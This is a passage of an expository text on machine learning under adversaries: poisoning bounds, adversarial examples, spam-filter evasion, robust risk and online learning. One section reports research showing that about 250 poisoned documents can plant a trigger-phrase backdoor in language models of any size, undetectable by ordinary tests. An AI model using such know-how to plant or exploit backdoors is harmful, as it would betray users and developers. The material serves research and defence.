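Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose a bank wants to estimate how many customers it has from a random sample of cheques, and every customer writes the same number of cheques. With a million customers, a sample of 10,000 cheques will contain about 50 pairs written by the same person, and the bank can estimate the number of customers from the number of pairs. An adaptive opponent, who sees the sample, can remove one cheque from each pair, only 0.5% of the total, and the remaining sample would fit any larger number of customers just as well. An oblivious opponent can't do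 this, because she doesn't know which customers will appear twice. Blanc and Valiant prove that the adaptive opponent here raises the necessary sample size from roughly the square root of the number of customers to roughly the number itself.

The equivalence also fails if the number of possible values is unlimited. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious opponent adds false examples, but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. They call the problem "somewhat contrived". A computer stores every example with finite precision, so in practice the equivalence holds.

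### A few hundred documents

All these limits depend on the share of the training data that is corrupt. If the number of false examples is fixed, their share falls as clean data accumulates, so in theory their effect should fade. Language models train on so much text that an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to write an enormous amount. Earlier experiments on corrupting the main training stage assumed shares such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents in the largest data set of the experiment described next.

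In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Some of the training documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, while 100 weren't enough. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect also appeared at about the same relative point in training, although the largest models had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

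Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of corrupt examples.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Corrupting 0.00016% of the training data can force only a tiny increase in risk, because risk is an average over inputs from $D$, and ordinary inputs almost never contain the phrase. A model that fails only on that phrase has practically the same risk as one that never fails, and a test on 10,000 ordinary inputs would almost certainly not reveal the difference. But the attacker can type the phrase herself once the model is in use, and the theorems don't limit the error on inputs she chooses.

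The examples with crossed sevens suggest why the number of corrupt documents can matter more than their share of the data. The clerk had to relabel 150 crossed sevens because the collection held 300, and a larger collection would have held more. If the crossed seven had never occurred in honest data, a handful of false examples would have been enough, however many other digits there were. Similarly, the corrupt documents make up all of the relevant data for a phrase that no honest document contains. The number needed then depends on how many examples a model requires to learn a new association. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution from the extra clean text.

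It is unclear how far the finding extends. The backdoors were simple, and the largest model was small by current commercial standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training developers do before releasing a model. In a related experiment, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. If the number of documents needed does stay nearly constant, though, larger data sets make an attack easier, because an attacker has more places to insert the same few documents.

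A guarantee can also be stated in numbers of documents, as in the one Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020. The learner divides the training data into, say, 1,000 parts by a fixed rule applied to each document separately, trains one classifier on each part, and lets them vote. Each false document ends up in only one part, so 250 of them can change at most 250 votes. A decision that wins by 800 votes to 200 would still win by at least 550 to 450, whatever the documents contain and however large the data set is. But each classifier learns from only a thousandth of the data, and a developer would have to train a thousand of them, so the method suits small classifiers much better than language models.

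## Inputs altered to cause a mistake

A spammer without access to a filter's training data can still wait until the filter is in use and then change her messages, which breaks both assumptions of the classical model.

Biggio illustrates this with SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up a weight for each word in a message. The perceptron algorithm learns the weights from training data. In his example, "buy" has a weight of 1 and "viagra" a weight of 5, and the filter blocks any message that scores more than 5. "Buy Viagra!" scores 6, so it is blocked. The spammer then adds "conference", with a weight of −2, and "meeting", with a weight of −3, which are both common in legitimate mail. The score falls to 1 and the message gets through, though the reader can still tell what is being sold.

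Words added at random would rarely have the same effect. Suppose only "conference" and "meeting" have negative weights in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Adding either one is enough to bring every message's score below 5 and get it through, but two words drawn at random would include at least one of them only about 4 times in 10,000.

If half of all mail is spam and the filter misclassified 1% of old messages, its error rate rises to about 50% once every spammer adds the two words. The generalisation guarantee accounts for this only through the total variation term, which is 0.50 here because half of all messages have changed. Retraining on the altered messages would change the weights, but spammers would then look for other words.

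### Why deliberate changes can be so small

The two lucky words are an extreme case because the rest of the vocabulary doesn't help the spammer. Deliberate changes also have a much larger effect than random ones when every feature matters a little. For example, a linear classifier might give each pixel in a 28 by 28 image a weight of +1 or −1. An opponent who changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 7.84. If each pixel still changes by 0.01 but a coin toss decides the direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by 0.28, which is 1/28 as much.

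The factor is the square root of the number of pixels, 784, and it doesn't require equal weights. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, a change $\delta$ moves the score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The worst change points straight along $w$ or against it, so its cosine is 1 or −1. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine averages $1/d$, because the squared cosines between $w$ and any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. A typical random change therefore has $1/\sqrt d$ of the effect of the worst change of the same length. In 784 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 has more than 7% of the worst effect.

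Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked instead how long a random change must be to alter the decision. For linear classifiers, it must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that works, although the exact factor varies a lot between random directions. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found the same factor for two common kinds of random noise, if the classifier's weights are also random.

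Even a little freedom to choose the change greatly reduces the length an opponent needs. When Fawzi and colleagues let her search within a random selection of $m$ dimensions, the necessary length drops to $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum, which is a factor of 10 when $m$ is 1% of $d$. By comparison, purely random noise would need a factor of about 400 for the large photographs in their experiments. They prove that roughly the same rule holds for nonlinear classifiers, as long as the boundary between classes doesn't curve too sharply. In tests on neural networks, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, the average length was within 10% of the prediction.

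### Spammers and filters as players in a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues replaced the assumption of neutrality with a game between a spammer and the designer of a spam filter. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who picks the changes with the lowest total penalty that get the message past the filter. The designer works out what those changes would be and builds the best filter for the resulting messages.

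Suppose 20 legitimate messages in a spam filter's training data contain both "viagra" and "conference", perhaps because some doctors were organising a meeting, and no spam does. An ordinary filter rightly lets messages with both words through. But if spammers are about to add "conference" to 1,000 messages about viagra, then 1,000 of the next 1,020 messages with both words will be spam. A designer who knows the spammers' costs can predict this before the first altered message arrives. The filter should now block the combination, even though it will also block the 20 legitimate messages.

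In experiments on spam detection, Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter built this way greatly outperformed a conventionally trained one. The comparison favours their filter because the simulated spammers behaved as the designer expected. In the basic version of the game, each side also has full knowledge of the other, and the spammer responds to the original filter without anticipating the improved one. Loan applicants in strategic classification play a similar game.

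Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied the problem soon afterwards. According to Biggio and Roli's survey, these papers were the first to show that a few well-chosen changes to a message can fool a linear spam filter while keeping the message readable.

Real spammers soon used tactics that no model had included. Around 2005, they began putting their text into attached images, which filters didn't read. Biggio and Roli recount that image spam arrived in large amounts in 2006 and 2007, and that defenders responded by running character recognition on the images. The spammers then covered the text with noise patterns that people could read through but machines couldn't. Character recognition failed because spammers, unlike people who write cheques, didn't want a machine to read their text.

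### From spam filters to images

For a while it seemed that more complicated classifiers might be safe. In early 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested detectors for malicious PDF files. Biggio quotes their finding that the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded half of the time against a linear classifier, but for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear one. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was hard to invert.

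Later that year, Biggio, Šrndić, Laskov and others showed that an opponent can find a damaging change without inverting anything, by treating the search as an optimisation problem and having a computer solve it approximately. They tested this on a nonlinear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and small changes to a 3 made it classify the digit as a 7. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, since the earlier figure of 0.025% had measured how well one particular attack worked.

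Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for deep neural networks in a paper first released in December 2013. They changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and a network that had recognised a school bus then classified it as an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Their paper drew far more attention than the work on spam, and Biggio and Roli object that many later authors date the whole field from it.

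The opponent may not need to know the classifier. According to Biggio, different classifiers for the same task tend to rely on the same features, so an input that fools one often fools another. The opponent can therefore train a substitute classifier on similar data and look for changes to the input that fool it.

### Risk with an opponent in it

A network can have a low risk on $D$ and still have a mistake close to every photograph, just as a model with a backdoor can pass an ordinary test. Learning theorists therefore use a second measure. Let $U(x)$ be the set of inputs into which an opponent can turn $x$, for example all images that differ from $x$ by at most 0.01 at every pixel. The robust risk is

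$$R_U(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,h(z)\neq y\ \text{ for some } z\in U(x)\,\big]$$

If the opponent can't change anything, $U(x)$ contains only $x$, and the robust risk equals the ordinary risk.

In the example that separated 1s from 7s by the length of the top stroke, the error rate was 15.9%. Random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to 18.6%. An opponent who can shift every stroke length by 0.5 in the direction that causes more errors raises it to 30.9%, because a 1 is then misread whenever its original stroke is longer than 0.5, rather than 1.

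The definition handles the responsive source by including the opponent's reaction in what counts as an error. $D$ is now the distribution of the original inputs, before anyone has altered them, and this may well be the same for every classifier. So Hoeffding's inequality applies again, and for a finished classifier and 10,000 test examples, the margin is 0.014 as before. However, somebody has to specify $U$ in advance, and a set that lists only added words doesn't cover a spammer who switches to images.

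Measuring robust risk also requires finding out whether $U(x)$ contains an input that the classifier gets wrong. This is easy for a linear classifier because the worst change is known. For a neural network, an exact answer is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually attack the network and count the successes. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, as the PDF detectors showed, so the measured robust risk may be far too low.

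### How many examples robustness takes

A classifier can be nearly perfect on ordinary inputs and useless against an opponent who alters them, because it has seen too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with two normally distributed classes. In a numerical version, each object has 10,000 features. In one class, each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 in some fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5.

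A learner can use a single example as its estimate of the pattern and compare new objects with it. The estimate is very noisy in each feature, but the noise averages out over 10,000 features, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one object in 10,000. But an opponent who can change each feature by up to 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, can exploit every random error in the estimate, and those errors add up.

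| Examples averaged | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 0.01% | 53% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 8% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 0.04% |

Four examples are easy to collect, but the number needed grows with the dimension. With 100 million features and noise of 50, one example is still enough for an ordinary risk below 0.01%. Against the opponent, the same method needs more than 100 examples to do better than chance. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if the noise increases with the dimension in this way, the number of examples that any learning algorithm needs against the opponent grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d/\log d$.

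In their proof the pattern is random, and a few noisy examples support only a small estimate of each feature's mean. The opponent subtracts this estimate from objects of one class and adds it to objects of the other. After that, nothing the learner knows separates the two classes. The opponent can calculate the shift from the training sample alone, without looking at the classifier, and it is the same for every object in a class. A deliberate shift fixed in advance is therefore enough to cause this part of the damage, even if the source doesn't respond to the classifier.

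The result depends heavily on the distribution. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, and the opponent can change each by less than 1, the classifier can undo the changes by rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why specially trained networks kept an accuracy of around 90% under attack on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost black and white. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a network trained in the same way withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

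The additional examples don't all need labels. A classifier errs somewhere in $U(x)$ only if it is wrong about $x$ itself or changes its answer within $U(x)$, so

$$R_U(h)\le R(h)+\Pr\big[\,h(z)\neq h(x)\ \text{ for some } z\in U(x)\,\big]$$

and nobody needs to know the true class to estimate the last term. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, build on this decomposition and improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images. More data doesn't always bring robust and ordinary classifiers closer together, though. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for two simple models that the gap between their errors on unaltered data can widen before it narrows.

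### Choosing the best classifier can fail

Empirical risk minimisation works for ordinary risk if the VC dimension is finite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this strategy can fail for robust risk, even if the VC dimension is 1 and the training data are unaltered i.i.d. examples.

A small example illustrates the construction. Suppose there are 30 typical images, all of the digit 7, far enough apart that an opponent can't turn one into another. Every classifier in the family reads all 30 correctly, but each also misreads altered versions of ten of them, and no other classifier misreads those same versions. For every choice of ten images, there is a classifier that misreads altered versions of those ten. The bank's customers produce only 20 of the 30 images. One classifier misreads only altered versions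 of the ten images that never occur, so its robust risk is zero.

The bank has a sample of ten digits and can avoid classifiers that make mistakes near them, but it can't tell which of the remaining images its customers also write. Whichever classifier it picks, on average at least half of the ten mistakes will be near images that do occur, giving a robust risk of about 25% or more. A larger sample would help in this case, but for any given sample size, a larger family of the same kind causes the same problem. Montasser and colleagues combine such families into one for which no sample is large enough.

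Using a classifier from outside the family avoids this problem. Because no two members share a mistake, a majority vote among any three of them is right everywhere. A learner that may return a classifier outside the family is called improper, and Montasser and colleagues prove that improper learners can achieve near-optimal robust risk for every family with a finite VC dimension. Their general method also uses a majority vote. The number of examples it needs may be exponential in the VC dimension, though the bound is much smaller for linear classifiers.

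So finite VC dimension remains sufficient for learning, but uniform convergence no longer explains why. In the example with the 7s, some classifiers can have zero empirical robust risk but high true robust risk at any sample size.

### Are these just ordinary errors?

Biggio concludes that the classical model can't handle adversarial tasks, which suggests a sharp distinction between random and deliberate errors. Biggio and colleagues point out that cross-validation can't detect the problem because it only rearranges the data collected at the design stage.

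Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, see more continuity. If a linear classifier misreads a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its numbers, then the nearest mistake is at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers. With $\sigma=0.1$, a typical noisy version is 5.54 away from the original. If the classifier gets only 1% of these wrong, there is a mistake at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer.

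Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that for several networks, the distances to the nearest known mistakes were close to those the formula gives. They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. For a given error rate under normally distributed noise, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy image farthest from a mistake. So if a classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of a mistake. Raising that distance to 0.5 would require an error rate below one noisy image in three million. Ford and colleagues trained one network on noisy images, and it still got 22.5% of new ones wrong.

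This is good evidence that no strange property of neural networks is needed to explain why small adversarial changes cause mistakes. Ordinary risk measures how much of the space the mistakes occupy, but an opponent cares how far away they are. In many dimensions, mistakes can occupy a tiny part of the space and still be close to almost every point in it. However, the theorem applies to images that already contain noise, and the evidence for clean photographs is experimental. There are also exceptions. A network robustly trained on MNIST resisted small changes but handled noise no better. On CIFAR-10, robust training helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy from 85% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast.

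In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a clearer difference between the two kinds of error. They used an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between the classes is known, and training that approximates unlimited data. Errors on test images were mostly near the true boundary, where people also find the task hard. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But when they allowed only altered images that the source could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest looked like ordinary hard cases.

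Most of the adversarial errors in that experiment were therefore in places where $D$ never produces inputs, so neither the training data nor a guarantee about $D$ gives any information about them. Training with random noise had a similar effect to restricting the opponent, which fits Ford and colleagues' view. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because errors under noise imply nearby adversarial errors, but a classifier that makes no errors on the source's own images can still make many just outside them. Neither result restores the classical guarantee for a spam filter, since Biggio's objection concerns inputs that an opponent selects after seeing the classifier, whatever causes the errors.

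### What real opponents do

Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers limit the opponent to changes too small to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues found few realistic attacks with that limit. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can use words that readers notice are odd, as long as they still understand the offer.

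An opponent may not need to alter any input. If a filter wrongly passes each spam message with an independent probability of 1%, a spammer who writes 100 different messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Robust risk with a small $U$ doesn't describe this opponent, and ordinary risk does so only if one accounts for her repeated attempts.

This criticism concerns the choice of $U$ and does not affect the theorems. Testing a classifier on small changes is still a useful minimum, because one that fails against a very restricted opponent is unlikely to do better against a less restricted one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of security than failing it is of insecurity.

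Even that minimum has proved difficult. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), up from 47% in 2018, with larger networks and a great deal of artificial training data. Accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100% by then. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% however much computing power developers used. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the permitted changes make an image stop looking like its original class. A reasonable answer to such an image counts as a mistake under the definition of robust risk.

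In a talk in October 2025, Biggio summed up research on such problems as "still small progress after 20+ years". He attributed this to the difficulty of reliable evaluation. Exact verification works only in simple cases, and many published defences looked strong because the attacks used to test them were faulty. Some widely used attack software contained programming errors. He considered attacks on language models more realistic but even harder to evaluate, because researchers lack a clear definition of a secure model.

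He is more hopeful about classifiers with few features and opponents who can change little. One method he describes limits the largest weights of a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps. In the spam filter, if no word could lower the score by more than 0.4, the spammer would need at least three helpful words instead of one. The limit may make the filter somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail. In another example, robust training raised the detection of altered attacks from 40% to more than 90% in a filter that protects websites from malicious database commands.

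## Guarantees that assume nothing about the data source

Every guarantee so far against a responsive source or a deliberate opponent has assumed some limit, such as on the share of cases that change or on what an opponent can do to an input. Online learning needs no such limit, but its guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only that the learner will do almost as well as the best rule on a given list, and that rule may be poor.

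Online learning has no separate training stage. On each of $T$ rounds, a feature vector $x_t$ arrives, the learner predicts a class $\hat y_t$, and only then finds out the true class $y_t$. Regret is the learner's total errors minus those of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t\neq y_t]-\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[h(x_t)\neq y_t]$$

If a spam filter makes 300 errors on 10,000 messages and the best of its candidate rules would have made 200, its regret is 100. The goal is to make regret grow more slowly than the number of messages $T$, so that the excess error rate tends to zero. The formula for regret contains no distribution $D$, so the messages may come from a stable population, a drifting one, or a spammer who watches every decision the filter makes.

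One restriction is unavoidable. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, attribute the reason to Thomas Cover, who noted in 1965 that even two rules are too many if the label may depend on the learner's prediction. Take the rules "always spam" and "never spam". An opponent who picks the label after seeing the prediction makes the learner wrong every time, while one of the two rules is right at least half of the time, so the regret is at least $T/2$. The theory therefore requires the opponent to choose the label before she sees the prediction, and it lets the learner randomise. She may know the odds, but not how the draw comes out. (Perdomo's forecaster of traffic jams had to randomise for a similar reason.)

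### Weights that shrink with every mistake

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm keeps a weight for each of $N$ rules. The randomised version, usually known as exponential weights or Hedge, works as follows:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. When $x_t$ arrives, draw one rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and give that rule's answer.
3. When the true class is known, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.
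4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t$. Let $p_t$ be the share of the weight that belongs to rules that are wrong in round $t$, which is also the learner's probability of being wrong. Then

$$W_{t+1}=W_t\,(1-p_t+p_te^{-\eta})\le W_t\,e^{-\eta p_t+\eta^2/8}$$

by the same inequality that completes the proof of Hoeffding's theorem. After $T$ rounds, the total weight is at most $N e^{-\eta\sum p_t+T\eta^2/8}$. But the best rule, with $L^*$ errors, still has a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

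$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\quad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}$$

The left-hand side is the expected regret. For 10,000 rounds and 100 rules, the bound is about 152 errors, or 1.5 per 100 rounds. Here $\eta$ is 0.061, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 6%, and a rule with 50 more mistakes than another has about 5% of the other's weight. This is a standard theorem from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, and researchers apply it to a variety of problems. For example, *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses it to study auctions. A learner who doesn't know $T$ in advance can let $\eta$ shrink over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for that case, which is 215 errors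 in the example.

The only randomness in the proof comes from the learner's own random draws. There is at most a 5% chance that bad luck in those draws adds more than 122 errors.

For a finite list of rules, giving up the i.i.d. assumption barely changes the size of the bound. The regret per round is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/2T}$, while the union bound for $n$ independent examples gave a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/2n}$. The union bound lets a bank predict its error rate on next year's cheques, but a regret bound only compares the learner with the best rule on the list, so it gives no error rate for the next message. If spammers find a way past every rule on the list and even the best one is wrong 4,000 times in 10,000, the theorem allows the learner to be wrong 4,152 times.

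### A thousand mistakes on a line

Infinite families make the difference much larger. One example is the family of threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1, where rule $h_a$ assigns class 1 to every $x\ge a$ and class 0 to the rest. Suppose one of these rules is always right. Given $n$ random examples, a learner can put its threshold anywhere between the largest point of class 0 and the smallest point of class 1. The true threshold lies in the same gap, so the learner can misclassify only points in that gap. On average, the gap has probability at most $2/(n+1)$, so with 1,000 examples the expected error is at most about 0.2%.

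An opponent who picks the points can make a deterministic learner err every time. She starts with 0.5. If the learner predicts class 1, she announces class 0, so the threshold must be above 0.5, and she continues with 0.75. If the learner now predicts class 0, she announces class 1 and continues with 0.625. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, but the interval never becomes empty. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, yet every threshold in the remaining interval classifies all 1,000 points correctly. A learner that randomises its predictions will still make about 500 mistakes if the opponent tosses a coin for each label.

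The Littlestone dimension measures how long an opponent can keep forcing mistakes. Its definition uses a tree with a point at each fork, where one branch stands for class 0 and the other for class 1. A family shatters the tree if, for every path from root to end, some rule in the family assigns exactly the classes along that path. The dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree that the family shatters. The VC dimension requires the opponent to choose all the points at the start, whereas in a tree the next point can depend on the earlier labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because they shatter the bisection tree (0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on) to any depth.

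If some rule in the family is always right, the Littlestone dimension $\ell$ is exactly the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. The opponent can force $\ell$ mistakes by walking down the tree. To make no more than that, the learner keeps a list of all rules that have been right so far, splits it by their answers on $x_t$, and predicts the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole list, because joining their trees at $x_t$ would then make a deeper one. So every mistake lowers the list's dimension. This exact count requires a deterministic learner and labels without noise, as *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) stresses. Ben-David and colleagues show that when no rule is perfect, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{\ell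 T}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Few useful families have a finite Littlestone dimension. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) gives the example of the family of rules that put at most $k$ points in class 1, which has dimension $k$, and calls such families "somewhat contrived". If at most three account numbers are fraudulent, for instance, a bank that trusts every number until it learns otherwise makes at most three mistakes.

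Finite precision makes thresholds learnable against the opponent, at least in theory. A family of $N$ rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2N$, so if the bank records a feature to six decimal places, the opponent can force no more than 19 mistakes. For linear rules with 240 features of eight bits each, the same counting argument gives a limit of about 460,000 mistakes.

The opponent's power comes from choosing each point after seeing the earlier labels. If she has to show the learner all 1,000 points in advance, only 1,001 threshold rules differ on those points, and a learner that goes with the majority of the rules that fit the labels so far makes at most nine mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* proves that in this setting, the number of mistakes on $n$ points always equals $n$, grows like $\log n$, or stays below a constant.

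Ben-David and colleagues also have a result that shows how much the second assumption, random noise, is worth by itself. Suppose the points arrive in the worst possible order, and some rule on a list of a million is right about every true class, but each recorded label is wrong with a probability of up to 20%. The expected number of times that the learner gets the true class wrong is then at most

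$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}=\frac{13.8}{0.2}\approx69$$

where $\eta$ is now the noise rate. This holds however long the sequence is, even though 10,000 rounds may contain 2,000 wrong labels. If the opponent also chooses the labels, the bound for 10,000 rounds is a regret of 263 errors, and it keeps growing with $\sqrt T$.

### An opponent who can't aim exactly

Bisection only works if the opponent can place each point with great precision. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying what happens when her choices are slightly randomized. The model that became standard, smoothed online learning, has a base distribution $\mu$ and a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In each round the opponent chooses a distribution, and the point is drawn at random from it. Her distribution may not give any set of points more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under $\mu$. With $\sigma=1$, all points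 are independent draws from $\mu$, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0, she can do almost anything.

For thresholds, a small amount of smoothing greatly reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform and $\sigma=0.01$, so the adversary has to spread each point over at least a hundredth of the interval. The learner always puts its threshold in the middle of the range that is still possible, so each mistake at least halves that range. After 16 mistakes, its length is at most $2^{-16}$, and the next point lands in it with probability at most $2^{-16}/0.01$, or 0.15%. In 1,000 rounds, the learner can therefore expect fewer than 18 mistakes, compared with 1,000 without smoothing.

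Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that this works for every family with a finite VC dimension $d$, even if the opponent bases each choice on everything that has happened so far. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(T/d\sigma)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof relates the opponent's points to independent draws from $\mu$. If we draw many points from $\mu$ in each round and accept each with a probability of $\sigma$ times the ratio between the opponent's density and that of $\mu$, the first accepted point has exactly the distribution that the opponent chose. If $\sigma=0.01$, a draw has a 1% chance of acceptance on average, so 1,146 draws per round are enough to find a point in all of 1,000 rounds with 99% probability. The opponent's 1,000 points are then a subset of about 1.1 million independent draws. If two rules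 almost never disagree on independent draws, the opponent can't make them disagree often either, so the learner can replace the infinite family with a finite list and run exponential weights.

To build that list, the learner has to know $\mu$, which is a substantial assumption because the classical theory needs no knowledge of $D$. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) removes this assumption for classification. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. For $\sigma=0.01$, the factor that depends on $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{1/\sigma}=10$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\sigma)}=2.1$ when $\mu$ is known. For one family with a VC dimension of 1, every learner makes at least 83 mistakes in 10,000 rounds against some such opponent, even though one rule in the family makes no mistakes.

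Blanchard's algorithm is too slow to use in practice, and engineers would rather reuse their existing software for empirical risk minimisation. But empirical risk minimisation, which always uses the rule with the fewest errors so far, can fail badly. If the only rules are "always spam" and "never spam", an opponent who knows which one is ahead can make every prediction wrong. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, show that adding random noise fixes this. In each round, their algorithm adds a fresh normally distributed number to the weight of every past example, then picks the rule with the smallest weighted total of errors. The noise settles near ties at random, so the opponent can't predict which rule will be used. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\mu$, $\sigma$ or $T$, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$,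 which is within a factor of about $\sqrt d$ of the best possible.

For predicting numbers rather than classes, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, reach the best rate up to logarithmic factors, again without knowing $\mu$. However, their method runs exponential weights over $(2T+1)^T$ prediction strategies, about $10^{230}$ for 100 rounds. They present it as a proof of what is possible and do not address computation.

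*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) gives a nearly complete answer to how much smoothness is necessary. Every family with a finite VC dimension is learnable if and only if sets with a tiny probability under some base distribution also have a small probability under every distribution the opponent may choose. The two probabilities don't have to be proportional. If the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the opponent can hit with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. She can then play the bisection game with regions in place of points and force a number of errors proportional to $\varepsilon T$. So some limit on the opponent is needed again once the family of rules is rich enough to be useful.

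It is unclear whether real opponents stay within this limit. With $\sigma=0.01$, a message that makes up one in a million under $\mu$ can make up at most one in 10,000 of the messages that arrive. A spammer who sends the same new text to everybody exceeds this limit on the first day, as spammers did when they switched to images. Smoothness is much more plausible when the features contain measurement noise that the opponent can't control.

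### Would another rule have met the same data?

The regret bound for a finite list holds even when the source reacts to the learner, so the theorem does not require a neutral source. But regret counts the errors that another rule would have made on the sequence that actually occurred, not on the different sequence that a responsive source would have produced if the learner had used that rule from the start.

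Suppose that each patient in the clinic example reacts to what the previous patient heard, with the same illness rates as before (70% after "progression", 40% after "no progression"). A clinic that always predicts "no progression" makes about 4,000 errors on 10,000 patients. On the same outcomes, always predicting "progression" would have been wrong about 6,000 times, so the clinic's regret is zero. But if the clinic had actually told every patient "progression", the outcomes would have changed, and it would have made about 3,000 errors.

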